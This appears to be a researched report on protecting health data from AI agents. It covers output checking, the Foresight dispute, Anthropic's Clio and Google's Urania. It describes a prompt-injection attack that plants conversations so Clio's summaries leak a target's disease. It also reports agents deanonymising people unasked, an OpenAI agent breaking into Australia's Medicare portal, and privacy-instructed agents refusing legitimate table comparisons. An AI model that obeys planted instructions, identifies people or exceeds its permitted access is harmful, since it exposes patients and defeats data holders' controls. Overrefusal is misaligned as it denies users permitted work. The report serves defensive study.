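A data lakehouse stores a company's raw files and database tables together. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) proposes an "agentic lakehouse", in which agents never access the storage directly. An agent writes a function and declares which tables it needs and the table it will produce. The platform fetches the inputs, runs the function in isolation without internet access, and writes the output to a branch, a separate version of the data that leaves the live tables unchanged. The branch may merge into the live data only if it passes a test chosen by the owner.

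In a test of a prototype, agents were asked to repair a data pipeline that had been deliberately broken with incompatible versions of two software packages. Success varied greatly between models, but the live data was not harmed even when a model failed, as GPT-5-mini did.

The proposal does more to protect the tables from the agent than to protect the people whose data they contain. The prototype's agent can query tables as it works, and its model runs at an outside provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the provider receives any rows the agent retrieves. A hospital could keep the platform but not let the agent query the tables. The agent's code would write its results to a branch, the final test would check them against the disclosure rules, and the agent would see only the tables that passed.

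### Who checks the checkers' workload?

Output checking requires people who understand both the statistics and the data. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* calls it complex, labour-intensive and often costly. It quotes DARE UK, a national programme for research data services, as finding "already significant issues with staffing resources". Services have published little about how often checkers make mistakes or disagree, so outsiders cannot tell what share of risky results gets through.

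The toolkit grew into SACRO, a British project to automate part of the work. SACRO runs alongside the analysis, so when the researcher's code makes a table, it can use the records behind each cell to count the patients and test for dominance directly. A program that examines only the finished table needs someone to specify what each number means, which can take longer than checking the table by hand. SACRO recommends whether to release the table. The researcher can ask for an exception, and a human checker makes the final decision.

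If such a tool finds that a count is too small, an agent could, for instance, merge two age bands and try again. But testing each table as the code makes it does not show what other research groups already hold. Tau-Argus, an older tool, can check linked tables for disclosures, but someone has to describe every table to it. That effort is worthwhile for a statistical office that publishes the same tables every year, but much less so for research that keeps changing.

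Human checking also limits how many results leave, because it is slow. Suppose each table takes 20 minutes to check. A research group that submits a few dozen tables a month keeps a checker busy for a day or two. An agent that compares 20 drugs in ten districts and five age bands can produce 1,000 tables in an afternoon, which would take one checker about 42 working days. If the hospital clears them faster by accepting whatever the software recommends, it loses the human judgement that the "semi-automated" design relies on.

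A better response is to make the agent choose which results to request. The hospital could let it run any number of analyses inside but release only a few results per project. That leaves fewer results to check, and fewer that someone could compare to work out an individual patient's data. But the limit makes exploratory research harder, because nobody knows in advance which tables will matter.

### Models, logs and free text

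Nobody can read a trained model the way a checker reads a table. Some kinds of model openly contain records. A nearest-neighbour model has to store patients' records because it predicts by looking up similar patients, and a support vector machine keeps some of its training records as part of its formula. A neural network stores only numerical weights, but it can memorise unusual records in them. A two-gigabyte model holds 16 billion bits, far more than the 1,000 needed for the hospital's diagnoses.

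Checkers can attack a model themselves, for example by testing whether it behaves differently on patients who were in its training data. A successful attack is a good reason to refuse release, but a failed one doesn't prove the model is safe, because someone may invent a better attack after the model is released. GRAIMatter, a British project, produced guidance and tools for such tests, and SACRO extended them. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, counts both among the foundations for its AI strategy.

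Some data holders avoid the question by treating trained models as data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes models trained on Taiwan's national health insurance records, which cover more than 99% of the population. Other researchers can get the models only if they obtain access to the records. UK LLC does not let any model leave.

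Long logs are difficult to check because an agent may write thousands of lines as it works, and one error message may contain the row that caused the error. Free text also has no cells to count, so a minimum-count threshold won't catch a sentence about "a dentist in her thirties who was admitted twice", even though it may identify Dana. The next section discusses this problem in summaries written by language models.

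### The Foresight dispute

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people. The data cover more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers trained the model in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where both the data and the model stay. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, could not see the data, the model or its outputs. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, also stressed at the May 2025 launch that the model and data remained under NHS control.

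Doctors objected to the project's purpose. Researchers were using GP records collected for Covid-19 research to train an AI model, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known about it. In a statement from the RCGP (2025), the college's chair wanted assurance that nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project on 29 May.

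NHS England defended its controls in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It said that approved researchers had worked under an agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed, and that results could leave only after a member of NHS staff had checked them.

The approval of the project itself was less thorough. In *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2025) explained that the agreement let the research consortium's own oversight committee approve individual projects. That committee included an NHS representative, but neither NHS England's independent advisory group nor its predecessor reviewed the projects individually.

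medConfidential went further in a complaint to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the records were still personal data, because removing names leaves the dates of medical events. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique, and anyone who recognises them can read the rest of her linked history. It also reports that NHS England had so far refused any request to take the model out.

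According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data, and that HDR UK was not, though its data science centre had arranged the access. medConfidential also reports that the ICO accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a Covid project. Little information is public. When asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of the information, according to its log of the request, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

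The researchers gave their own account in an August 2026 preprint. In the passage medConfidential quotes, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, predicted Covid-19 outcomes and calculated overall performance scores. They had not yet asked to export these aggregate results through the environment's output-checking service.

medConfidential asks what the publicity of May 2025 was based on if no results had left. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) challenges the team to produce checked results, admit that the claims had no basis, or admit to ignoring the Five Safes. Much of the publicity described what the model might do one day, which required no results. NHS England's case study is harder to defend, because it claims that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". If that judgement came from researchers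 describing what they had seen inside, their description was itself an output that nobody had checked. None of these accounts alleges that Foresight's patient records left the environment, so the dispute is mainly about who approved the project and what its supporters claimed for it.

medConfidential's remedy is to test models inside and release what researchers learn from them, such as which patients do better on a certain drug. Other people can check and challenge a finding like that, whereas a model of several gigabytes may contain patient data that nobody can detect. This would serve the hospital's drug study well. It would not put a prediction tool in a doctor's surgery, because that requires either releasing the model or keeping it inside and answering questions about new patients one at a time. Those answers could leak information about the training data too.

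### What European law will require

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which became law in 2025, requires a checked environment for much of the reuse of health data in the EU. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029. A health data access body in each country will issue permits and give permit holders access to records only inside a secure processing environment. The environment must admit only the people named in the permit, show them only the data the permit covers, log what they do, and keep the logs for at least a year.

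Permit holders may download only non-personal data, including anonymised statistics, and the access body must review what they ask to download. The regulation gives this decision to the access body but leaves much of it to the reviewer's judgement. For example, researchers may train AI models on the data, but it is hard to tell whether a trained model counts as non-personal. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that this depends on the model, especially on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

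An AI agent cannot be named in a permit, so it would presumably have to work under the supervision of someone who is. The regulation also offers a simpler route that suits an outside agent better. An applicant can request statistics, and the access body returns an anonymised answer without giving the applicant access to the records.

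## Is it safe to release a language model's summaries of private text?

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 messages that patients sent to its advice line, and the research group wants to know what they were about. A language model could read the messages and write a summary in minutes. The hospital would then have to decide whether the summary identifies any patient, without the cell counts it would use to check a table.

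The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and tests. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the post that introduced it, *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024).

### How Clio works

Suppose Dana asks Claude whether a new drug could explain her tiredness, and mentions her age, job and diagnosis. If her conversation is in Clio's random sample, it goes through five steps:

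1. A small, cheap model answers a set question about the conversation, such as what the user wants. The answer is called a facet. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so Dana's facet might be "asked whether a medicine could cause fatigue".
2. Software converts each facet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar facets into clusters.
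3. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out anything private.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

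Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. They used several imperfect layers of privacy protection because they considered differential privacy difficult to apply to rich prose descriptions. A later layer may catch a private detail that an earlier one missed, although they acknowledge that several layers could miss the same detail.

They used the grading model to measure how well this works on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the original conversations and about 1.5% of the facets scored 1 or 2. Almost all the final summaries scored 5, and none scored below 4.

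These results depend on the grader, which correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. To make the private examples, Tamkin and colleagues added invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless summaries. The test therefore shows that the grader recognises details that look private, but not whether it would notice a summary that is revealing only to someone who already knows Dana's age and job. Also, no one had written conversations designed to make the system leak private information.

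Anthropic also applies the full set of layers only when it uses the tool for research. When it looks for misuse, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final grading, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In the pilot Anthropic announced in August 2026, each of the three outside research groups had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The samples came from April and May and left out business customers.

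Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the checks. After each group had tested its questions on public chats, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Once Claude had answered the questions, staff read every cluster description before passing it to the group. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters. Where a cluster described misuse, they withheld only accounts of how people had got round Claude's safeguards. The groups' contracts let Anthropic review their write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that could help with misuse, but not block findings it disliked. Anthropic then published the same cluster data the groups had received.

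According to Anthropic, the Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

Claude's descriptions are less reliable than a count of database rows. If asked what Claude did wrong, it will find a fault in every conversation, even if the fault is small. It also tends to assume the worst, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is.

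Anthropic also paid for an outside test of the release's privacy. It gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to test them. Anthropic asked the lab in writing to imitate a competent outsider who can search public sources, use the best AI models and read everything Anthropic publishes about the method. The attacker would succeed by linking an identifiable person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about someone, or exposing a small group or an organisation.

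The lab could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the project. Still, it shows that specific wording can get from conversations into a published description despite all the layers and a human review. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

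The appendix also acknowledges that readers can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction, as with the hospital's tables. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

The audit is good evidence that an outsider cannot identify people just by reading this release. But the lab received finished clusters, so it could not test what happens when an attacker adds conversations before the analysis begins.

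### An attacker who joins the pool

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested this in *CLIOPATRA*, published in March 2026 and revised for the NeurIPS conference later that year. They ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with invented medical conversations as targets, so no real user was at risk.

The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease from a conversation that mentions all four. The attacker can open several accounts and practise on the models that Clio uses. They also know the minimum cluster size, which was 50 in the tests.

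The attacker adds 49 identical conversations about a patient with the same age, gender and symptom as the target. If Clio puts the target's conversation in the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster. The planted conversations contain instructions that survive the first model's rewriting and lead the second model to include the patient's medical history in its summary. Only the target's conversation contains a medical history, so the disease in the summary is the target's.

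The minimum group size is supposed to hide each person among at least 49 others, but here the attacker wrote all 49 of the other texts. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted in *Research highlight*, calls this a clever new take on an old attack. Researchers have known for decades that an attacker who can add records can defeat minimum group sizes.

Annamalai and colleagues hid 100 target conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The first layer often failed before the attacker had done anything. Claude Haiku 3 was told to leave out identifying details, but it kept the disease in 49 of the 100 facets.

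In the revised paper, the attacker names a disease only when a published summary supports it, and is almost always right. The attack succeeded for 65% of targets when the copy of Clio used Qwen models and 17% when it used Claude models. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, more often than the attack succeeded against Claude, but someone who guesses cannot tell which guesses are right.

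The first version of the paper gives higher success rates, 81% for Qwen and 39% for Claude. Its attacker had to name a disease for every target, even when the summaries did not help, so those figures include lucky guesses.

Another test ruled out lucky guesses by replacing the disease with an API key, a long random password that lets a program use an online service. With Claude models, the attacker recovered the exact key in 56 of 100 cases. However, the invented conversations included a request to keep the key unchanged, which probably made the key more likely to survive the first step.

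### Why the grading model missed it

Annamalai and colleagues tested the grader on 163 summaries that had revealed a disease to an attacker who knew five symptoms. The grader should have removed these summaries, but it gave none of them a failing grade and gave 57.7% the top grade. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the medical conditions were generic. A stronger grading model did no better.

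Each of those reasons makes sense if the reader knows nothing else. A summary about a 34-year-old woman with fatigue and a certain diagnosis could describe thousands of people. But the grader has no information showing that 49 of the 50 conversations are fake, or that the attacker chose the details to match Dana.

A human reviewer has the same problem. Annamalai and colleagues also tested a disguised attack, which replaced the age and gender in the summary with a number that only the attacker would recognise. With Claude models, the attack worked about as well as before, though 18% of the summaries still mentioned age or gender.

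Larger pools gave much better protection. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could name the disease of 26 of the 100 targets when the pool held 1,000 conversations, 8 when it held 10,000 and 2 when it held 100,000. In a large pool, the target's conversation is more likely to resemble other real conversations and join their cluster instead of the attacker's. Anthropic's pilot used larger pools than any of these, but the hospital's 1,000 messages would be as exposed as the smallest pool.

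### Could someone do this to Anthropic?

Anthropic considers the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study's sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large number of others, form a cluster, and pass review by both the grader and the staff.

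The attack paper answers some of these points. An attacker can plant extra copies to allow for sampling, and can make no claim when the attack fails. Opening many accounts is realistic, since Tamkin and colleagues report using Clio to find networks of automated accounts. The attacker needs a curious employee to read summaries that stay inside the company, but can read published ones directly, as anyone can now do with the pilot's results. Desfontaines had suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing its data publicly.

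Sampling is Anthropic's best defence against an attack on one particular conversation. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker could plant 50,000 copies to get about 50 into the sample, but the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Sampling protects people less if they often discuss the same illness, because someone with 100 such conversations has about a 10% chance that at least one is included. It offers no protection if the data holder analyses every record, as the hospital would with only 1,000 messages.

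Other AI companies have similar systems. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system assigns conversations to fixed labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. A fixed label cannot contain a sentence about Dana's medical history, but an attacker could still supply 99 of the 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Adding noise to the words

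*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system designed to release summaries with differential privacy. The system adds noise at three points. First, a differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters of conversations, so one conversation has little effect on how the others are grouped. Second, the system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. Third, a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the number of times each keyword appears. Another model then writes the summary from the most common keywords, without access to any conversation.

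If Dana's conversation is the only one in its cluster with the keyword "leukaemia", the true count is one. With an ε of 1 for the keyword counts, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7, so her keyword does not stand out from keywords that nobody used. A keyword from 60 conversations probably still appears on the list. Writing the summary is post-processing, so it cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

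The model that writes the summary sees only keywords, so planted instructions cannot reach it. But if the noise is small, a keyword from a single conversation can still get through to the model. The claim by Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, that this method makes it "impossible" for planted instructions to make the model reveal sensitive data is therefore too strong.

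The noise removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The table gives the total ε for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
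| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four private settings to about 300 at the strictest. Between the two weakest settings, it fell by only 11%, while the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which, and researchers who used the summaries would not know either.

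The summaries also become vague. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to choose between the two systems' summaries, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because when the model scored the summaries separately, both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice the lost detail more.

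### What does an epsilon of 25 promise?

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a simplified version of Urania, and made the attack easier by putting every possible disease on the keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker was right when it named a disease, if it already knew five symptoms.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
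| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

At ε = 25, the attacker did no better than a language model guessing from the five symptoms alone, which was right half the time. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer rely on the summary. At ε = 50, the attack on the Qwen version was as reliable as the attack on Clio.

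An ε of 25 gives almost no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because it allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion. An attacker who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Dana had a disease could end up more than 99.99% sure. Annamalai and colleagues say that values this large would probably give inadequate protection in the worst case. They chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's grader.

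The good result at ε = 25 therefore depends on the attack used. The guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows every other conversation and uses the best possible method, and this attacker had neither advantage. A better attack may extract far more from the same summaries without breaking the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues' own privacy test shows that a weak attack can be misleading. They tried to detect whether one medical conversation was in a set of about 100, using a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The attack scored 0.53 on Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 on the simplified Clio, so Clio looked almost as safe as Urania despite having no formal protection. The later attack recovered diseases from a fuller copy of Clio with near certainty.

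Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both the Urania paper and the attack on Clio, so an independent comparison would be useful. But the designs differ regardless of who tests them. Urania's operator can reduce ε until the privacy guarantee is meaningful, provided the remaining summaries are still useful. With Clio, nobody can calculate how much the layers of protection might reveal to a future attacker.

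### Whose privacy does a conversation affect?

Even a small ε in Urania would protect one conversation, not one person. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

Protecting every user would not protect the people they talk about. Suppose Dana goes on leave, and 60 colleagues each ask Claude how to support a dentist with her diagnosis. Clio counts 60 accounts, so the cluster passes the minimum size even though every conversation is about Dana. Only the models' instructions to leave out private details would protect her. Urania's noise is designed to hide one conversation, so it would not hide a keyword that 60 conversations share.

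The hospital could write a list of topics in advance, have a model assign each message to its advice line to one of them, and release only noisy counts, much as Google's enclave-based system does. If each patient sent one message, an ε of 1 would usually change a count of 200 by no more than two or three. A list written in advance cannot mention Dana, but the counts would miss any problem that nobody at the hospital thought to include.

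## How much do capable agents strengthen inference attacks?

Privacy researchers designed the attacks on Clio, Diffix and the 2010 census tables. If every inference attack required that kind of expertise, few people could attack the hospital's data. A capable agent could increase the threat in five ways: by supplying the expertise, persisting through thousands of queries, finding auxiliary information, working alongside copies of itself, and discovering flaws in the software that protects the data. The evidence is strongest for auxiliary information and weakest for software flaws.

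### Automated attacks before AI agents

Designing an attack on a query system by hand can take months. In *QuerySnout*, Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) describe a program that designs attacks by trial and error. They tested it on a version of Diffix and on a simplified copy of TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses for census tables. The copy hid counts of four or fewer and changed the others by up to two.

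Suppose the target is Dana and the attacker knows five facts about her. For each fact, a query can select people who match Dana, select people who differ from her, or ignore the fact. It can do the same with the diagnosis. This gives 3⁶, or 729, possible queries, but about 10¹³¹ ways to choose a set of 100. QuerySnout searches these sets by imitating evolution:

1. The attacker builds thousands of practice tables from records similar to the hospital's. Each contains Dana's record with a diagnosis chosen at random, and each sits behind the attacker's own copy of the query system.
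2. The program makes up 100 random sets of 100 queries and runs them on the practice tables.
3. For each set, it trains a simple statistical model to guess Dana's diagnosis from the answers. The set's score is how often the model guesses correctly.
4. It keeps the best sets and makes altered copies of the high scorers, for example by duplicating a query and changing one condition.
5. After up to 200 rounds, the attacker sends the best set to the real system.

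Random guesses at the target's secret would be right half the time. On three public datasets, QuerySnout was right 78% to 80% of the time against Diffix, compared with 73% to 77% for the best attack by human experts. Against TableBuilder, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with 57% to 78% for the best expert attack. If the attacker already knew every record except the target's secret, QuerySnout's accuracy rose to 88% to 92% against Diffix and 97% to 99% against TableBuilder.

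Almost all of this accuracy came from differencing, which the program found on its own, though its design made this easier. Creţu and colleagues included the step that copies and alters queries after noticing that many known attacks use pairs of similar queries.

### What expertise now costs

QuerySnout still needs someone who can set it up. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an agent in *AttackPilot*, which appeared at a conference in 2026 as *InferPilot*.

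The agent attacked 20 image-recognition models that answered queries online, such as one that estimates a person's age from a photograph. It tried to determine whether a given image was in the training data, copy the model, reconstruct training images and, where possible, infer a sensitive attribute such as gender. Most of these attacks involve training a substitute model on similar data, so the attacker has to choose a suitable dataset, type of model and settings. A hospital that offered a prediction model to outsiders would face the same kinds of attack.

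With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the agent completed every attack in every run. A run took about 17 minutes and cost $0.63. The table compares the agent's average accuracy with that of a human expert.

| Attack | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Was this image in the training data? | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Infer a sensitive attribute | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Copy the model | 52.0% | 49.2% |

The comparison favors the agent because the expert used a standard toolkit at its default settings and did not tune the attacks to each target. The agent had ready-made attack scripts, suitable datasets and step-by-step guidance for each difficult choice. A general-purpose agent with the same scripts and data but no guidance completed only 26.3% of its runs. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can cheaply carry out known attacks once an expert has supplied the scripts, data and guidance, but not that it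 can invent new ones. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and may need less guidance.

### Persistence and practice

An agent can keep sending queries long after a person would have given up, but this strengthens an attack only if each answer adds information. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* found in tests that repeated queries improved an attacker's estimates of someone's health measurements when the system added fresh noise to each answer, but not when it reused its first noisy answer.

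An attacker who can practise elsewhere also needs fewer queries to the real system. QuerySnout did most of its work on the attacker's own machines and sent the real system only 100 queries. When Creţu and colleagues limited it to ten queries, it was still right 69.3% of the time against Diffix on one of the datasets. A hospital that watched for unusually heavy use would probably not notice ten queries. Practising requires a copy of the query system, or enough public information to build one. Publishing the software therefore helps attackers practise as well as letting outsiders check it.

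Agents can also adapt to query limits. Wu and colleagues restricted their agent to 3,000 queries and gave it a tool for picking the most informative ones. Its copies of the target models became more accurate on all five datasets, and on one, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.0%.

### Finding out who someone is

Auxiliary information used to be hard to get because a person had to look for it. In a well-known attack published in 2008, two researchers had to design a special method to match nameless film ratings released by Netflix to named profiles on a public film site. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar task with only general instructions.

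Each agent received 1,000 nameless rating histories and a few ratings from one of the users. On average, half of those ratings had been deliberately changed by one star, and the dates could be wrong by up to three weeks. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time. The 2008 method did so 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% if it allowed for the full error in the dates. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, because it often could not choose between several plausible users. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time.

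An attacker who has no list of candidates can search the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

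At that price, an attacker could try to identify all 1,000 of the hospital's patients for at most $4,000. The success rate would probably be lower, because a row in a table contains much less information about a person than years of forum posts. People who link their accounts publicly are also easier to identify than people who try to hide. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of its answers correct and two wrong, although they could not be certain of the identities.

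They also built a cheaper system for matching people in bulk. It summarises each profile, finds the most similar candidates, and has a language model choose among them. They tested it by searching about 89,000 candidates for the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users. The system found 45.1% of the accounts with its threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right. An adapted version of the 2008 method found 0.1%. AI providers would find this hard to block, because summarising, searching and ranking are ordinary tasks.

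### The newest models

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested more recent models in October 2026. They needed interviews whose subjects they knew for certain, so they had a language model write 822 imaginary ones. Each was based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on a Reddit forum. They removed names and other direct identifiers, and blocked search results from that forum.

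The five best of 15 set-ups each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can run without a provider watching for misuse. All the people had pages about themselves online, so the rate for the general public would be lower.

The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether a name was correct. For the six strongest set-ups, an attacker who kept only the names given with high confidence would have raised the share that were correct from 18–45% to 89–97%.

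Three of the models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. So an agent inside the hospital's enclave still has some auxiliary information even with no network connection.

Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had identified. The table gives the average success rate across 12 set-ups.

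| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and organisations with standard software | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Interviews are commonly masked with standard software, but at least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. The software looks for names and places, but people can often be identified from an ordinary description of a job, a project and how long it lasted. Using false details worked better, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details may also make the interviews less useful for research. *LLM Anonymization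 Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes measuring that loss by checking how many facts about the speakers remain in rewritten interviews.

The instruction to protect privacy can only prevent accidental identification, because a deliberate attacker would leave it out. Even when models followed it, they sometimes kept searching. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, yet its searches returned the person's name for 62% of the interviews. The search company or anyone who could read the agent's log might still have learned who the person was.

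### Agents that overstep without being asked

An agent may identify people even when its user has no interest in who they are. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small tables that had exactly one person in common, with names removed from one table. In some tests, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these tests, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%.

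An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7%, 5% and zero, but also made the agents somewhat less useful. Their usefulness scores, which measure task completion on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude 4.5, from 0.82 to 0.75 for o4-mini and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5. When the user asked the agent to find a particular person, the instruction reduced Claude 4.5's success rate from 98% to 3%, but its usefulness score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because the agent also refused legitimate comparisons of the two tables. GPT-5's success rate fell from 85% to 2%, and its usefulness score only from 0.87 to 0.82.

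In these tests, the agents used only data that the user had given them. In June 2026, however, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Portal (Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task at the time. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it gained access to public and non-public files.

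The incident became public in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, he also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company had taken to disclose the breach, and the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

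This was an access failure, not an inference attack, because the agent got the files directly instead of working out their contents from permitted answers. Adding noise to the portal's statistics would not have prevented it. Even if the hospital approves the research group and its project, the group's agent may not stay within the approved route. If the hospital keeps its patient records on the same server as its query service, an agent that breaks into the server can read the records regardless of the privacy budget.

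### Copies and software flaws

Copies of an agent can help an attacker by opening more accounts or by dividing up the work. More accounts help only against per-account limits.

When Wu and colleagues added a controller to the general-purpose agent and gave each attack to a separate agent, the completion rate rose from 26.3% to 78.0%. The single agent had filled its memory with details of one attack and lost track of the others. The attacks were still weak, however, until the separate agents also had expert guidance. The experiment did not have agents combine what they had learned about a person.

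There is less evidence that agents can find flaws in privacy software. Google's review of Intel's enclave technology used AI models among other methods, but it does not show how much they contributed. The rounding flaws in differential privacy libraries are a natural target for agents because the code is often public, the errors involve a few lines of arithmetic, and an agent can test a suspected flaw thousands of times on its own machine. However, human researchers found those flaws, and no one appears to have published measurements of how well agents find similar ones.

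### The missing trial

There also appears to be no published trial of a leading AI agent against a query service with a privacy budget, or against a research data service that checks its outputs. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent across databases, files, memory and other tools under a single privacy policy.

In the closest test, Wang and colleagues attacked database agents that had no privacy budgets, minimum group sizes or added noise to stop attackers from combining answers. When the attacker let DB-GPT plan the queries, the attack succeeded in 40% of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, but only 8% with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 and 4% with Gemini 3 Flash.

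These low rates are weak evidence of how much the models could help an attacker. The agents belonged to the data holder and were instructed to follow its rules, so an attack could fail because the model refused to help. An attacker can choose a model that does not refuse, or split the job into harmless-looking steps. A useful trial would give an attacker their own agent, a realistic budget and access to the web, then compare their success with that of an attacker who never sees any answers.

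### Which protections depend on the attacker's ability?

Without such a trial, the hospital has to judge each mechanism by what an attacker would need to defeat it.

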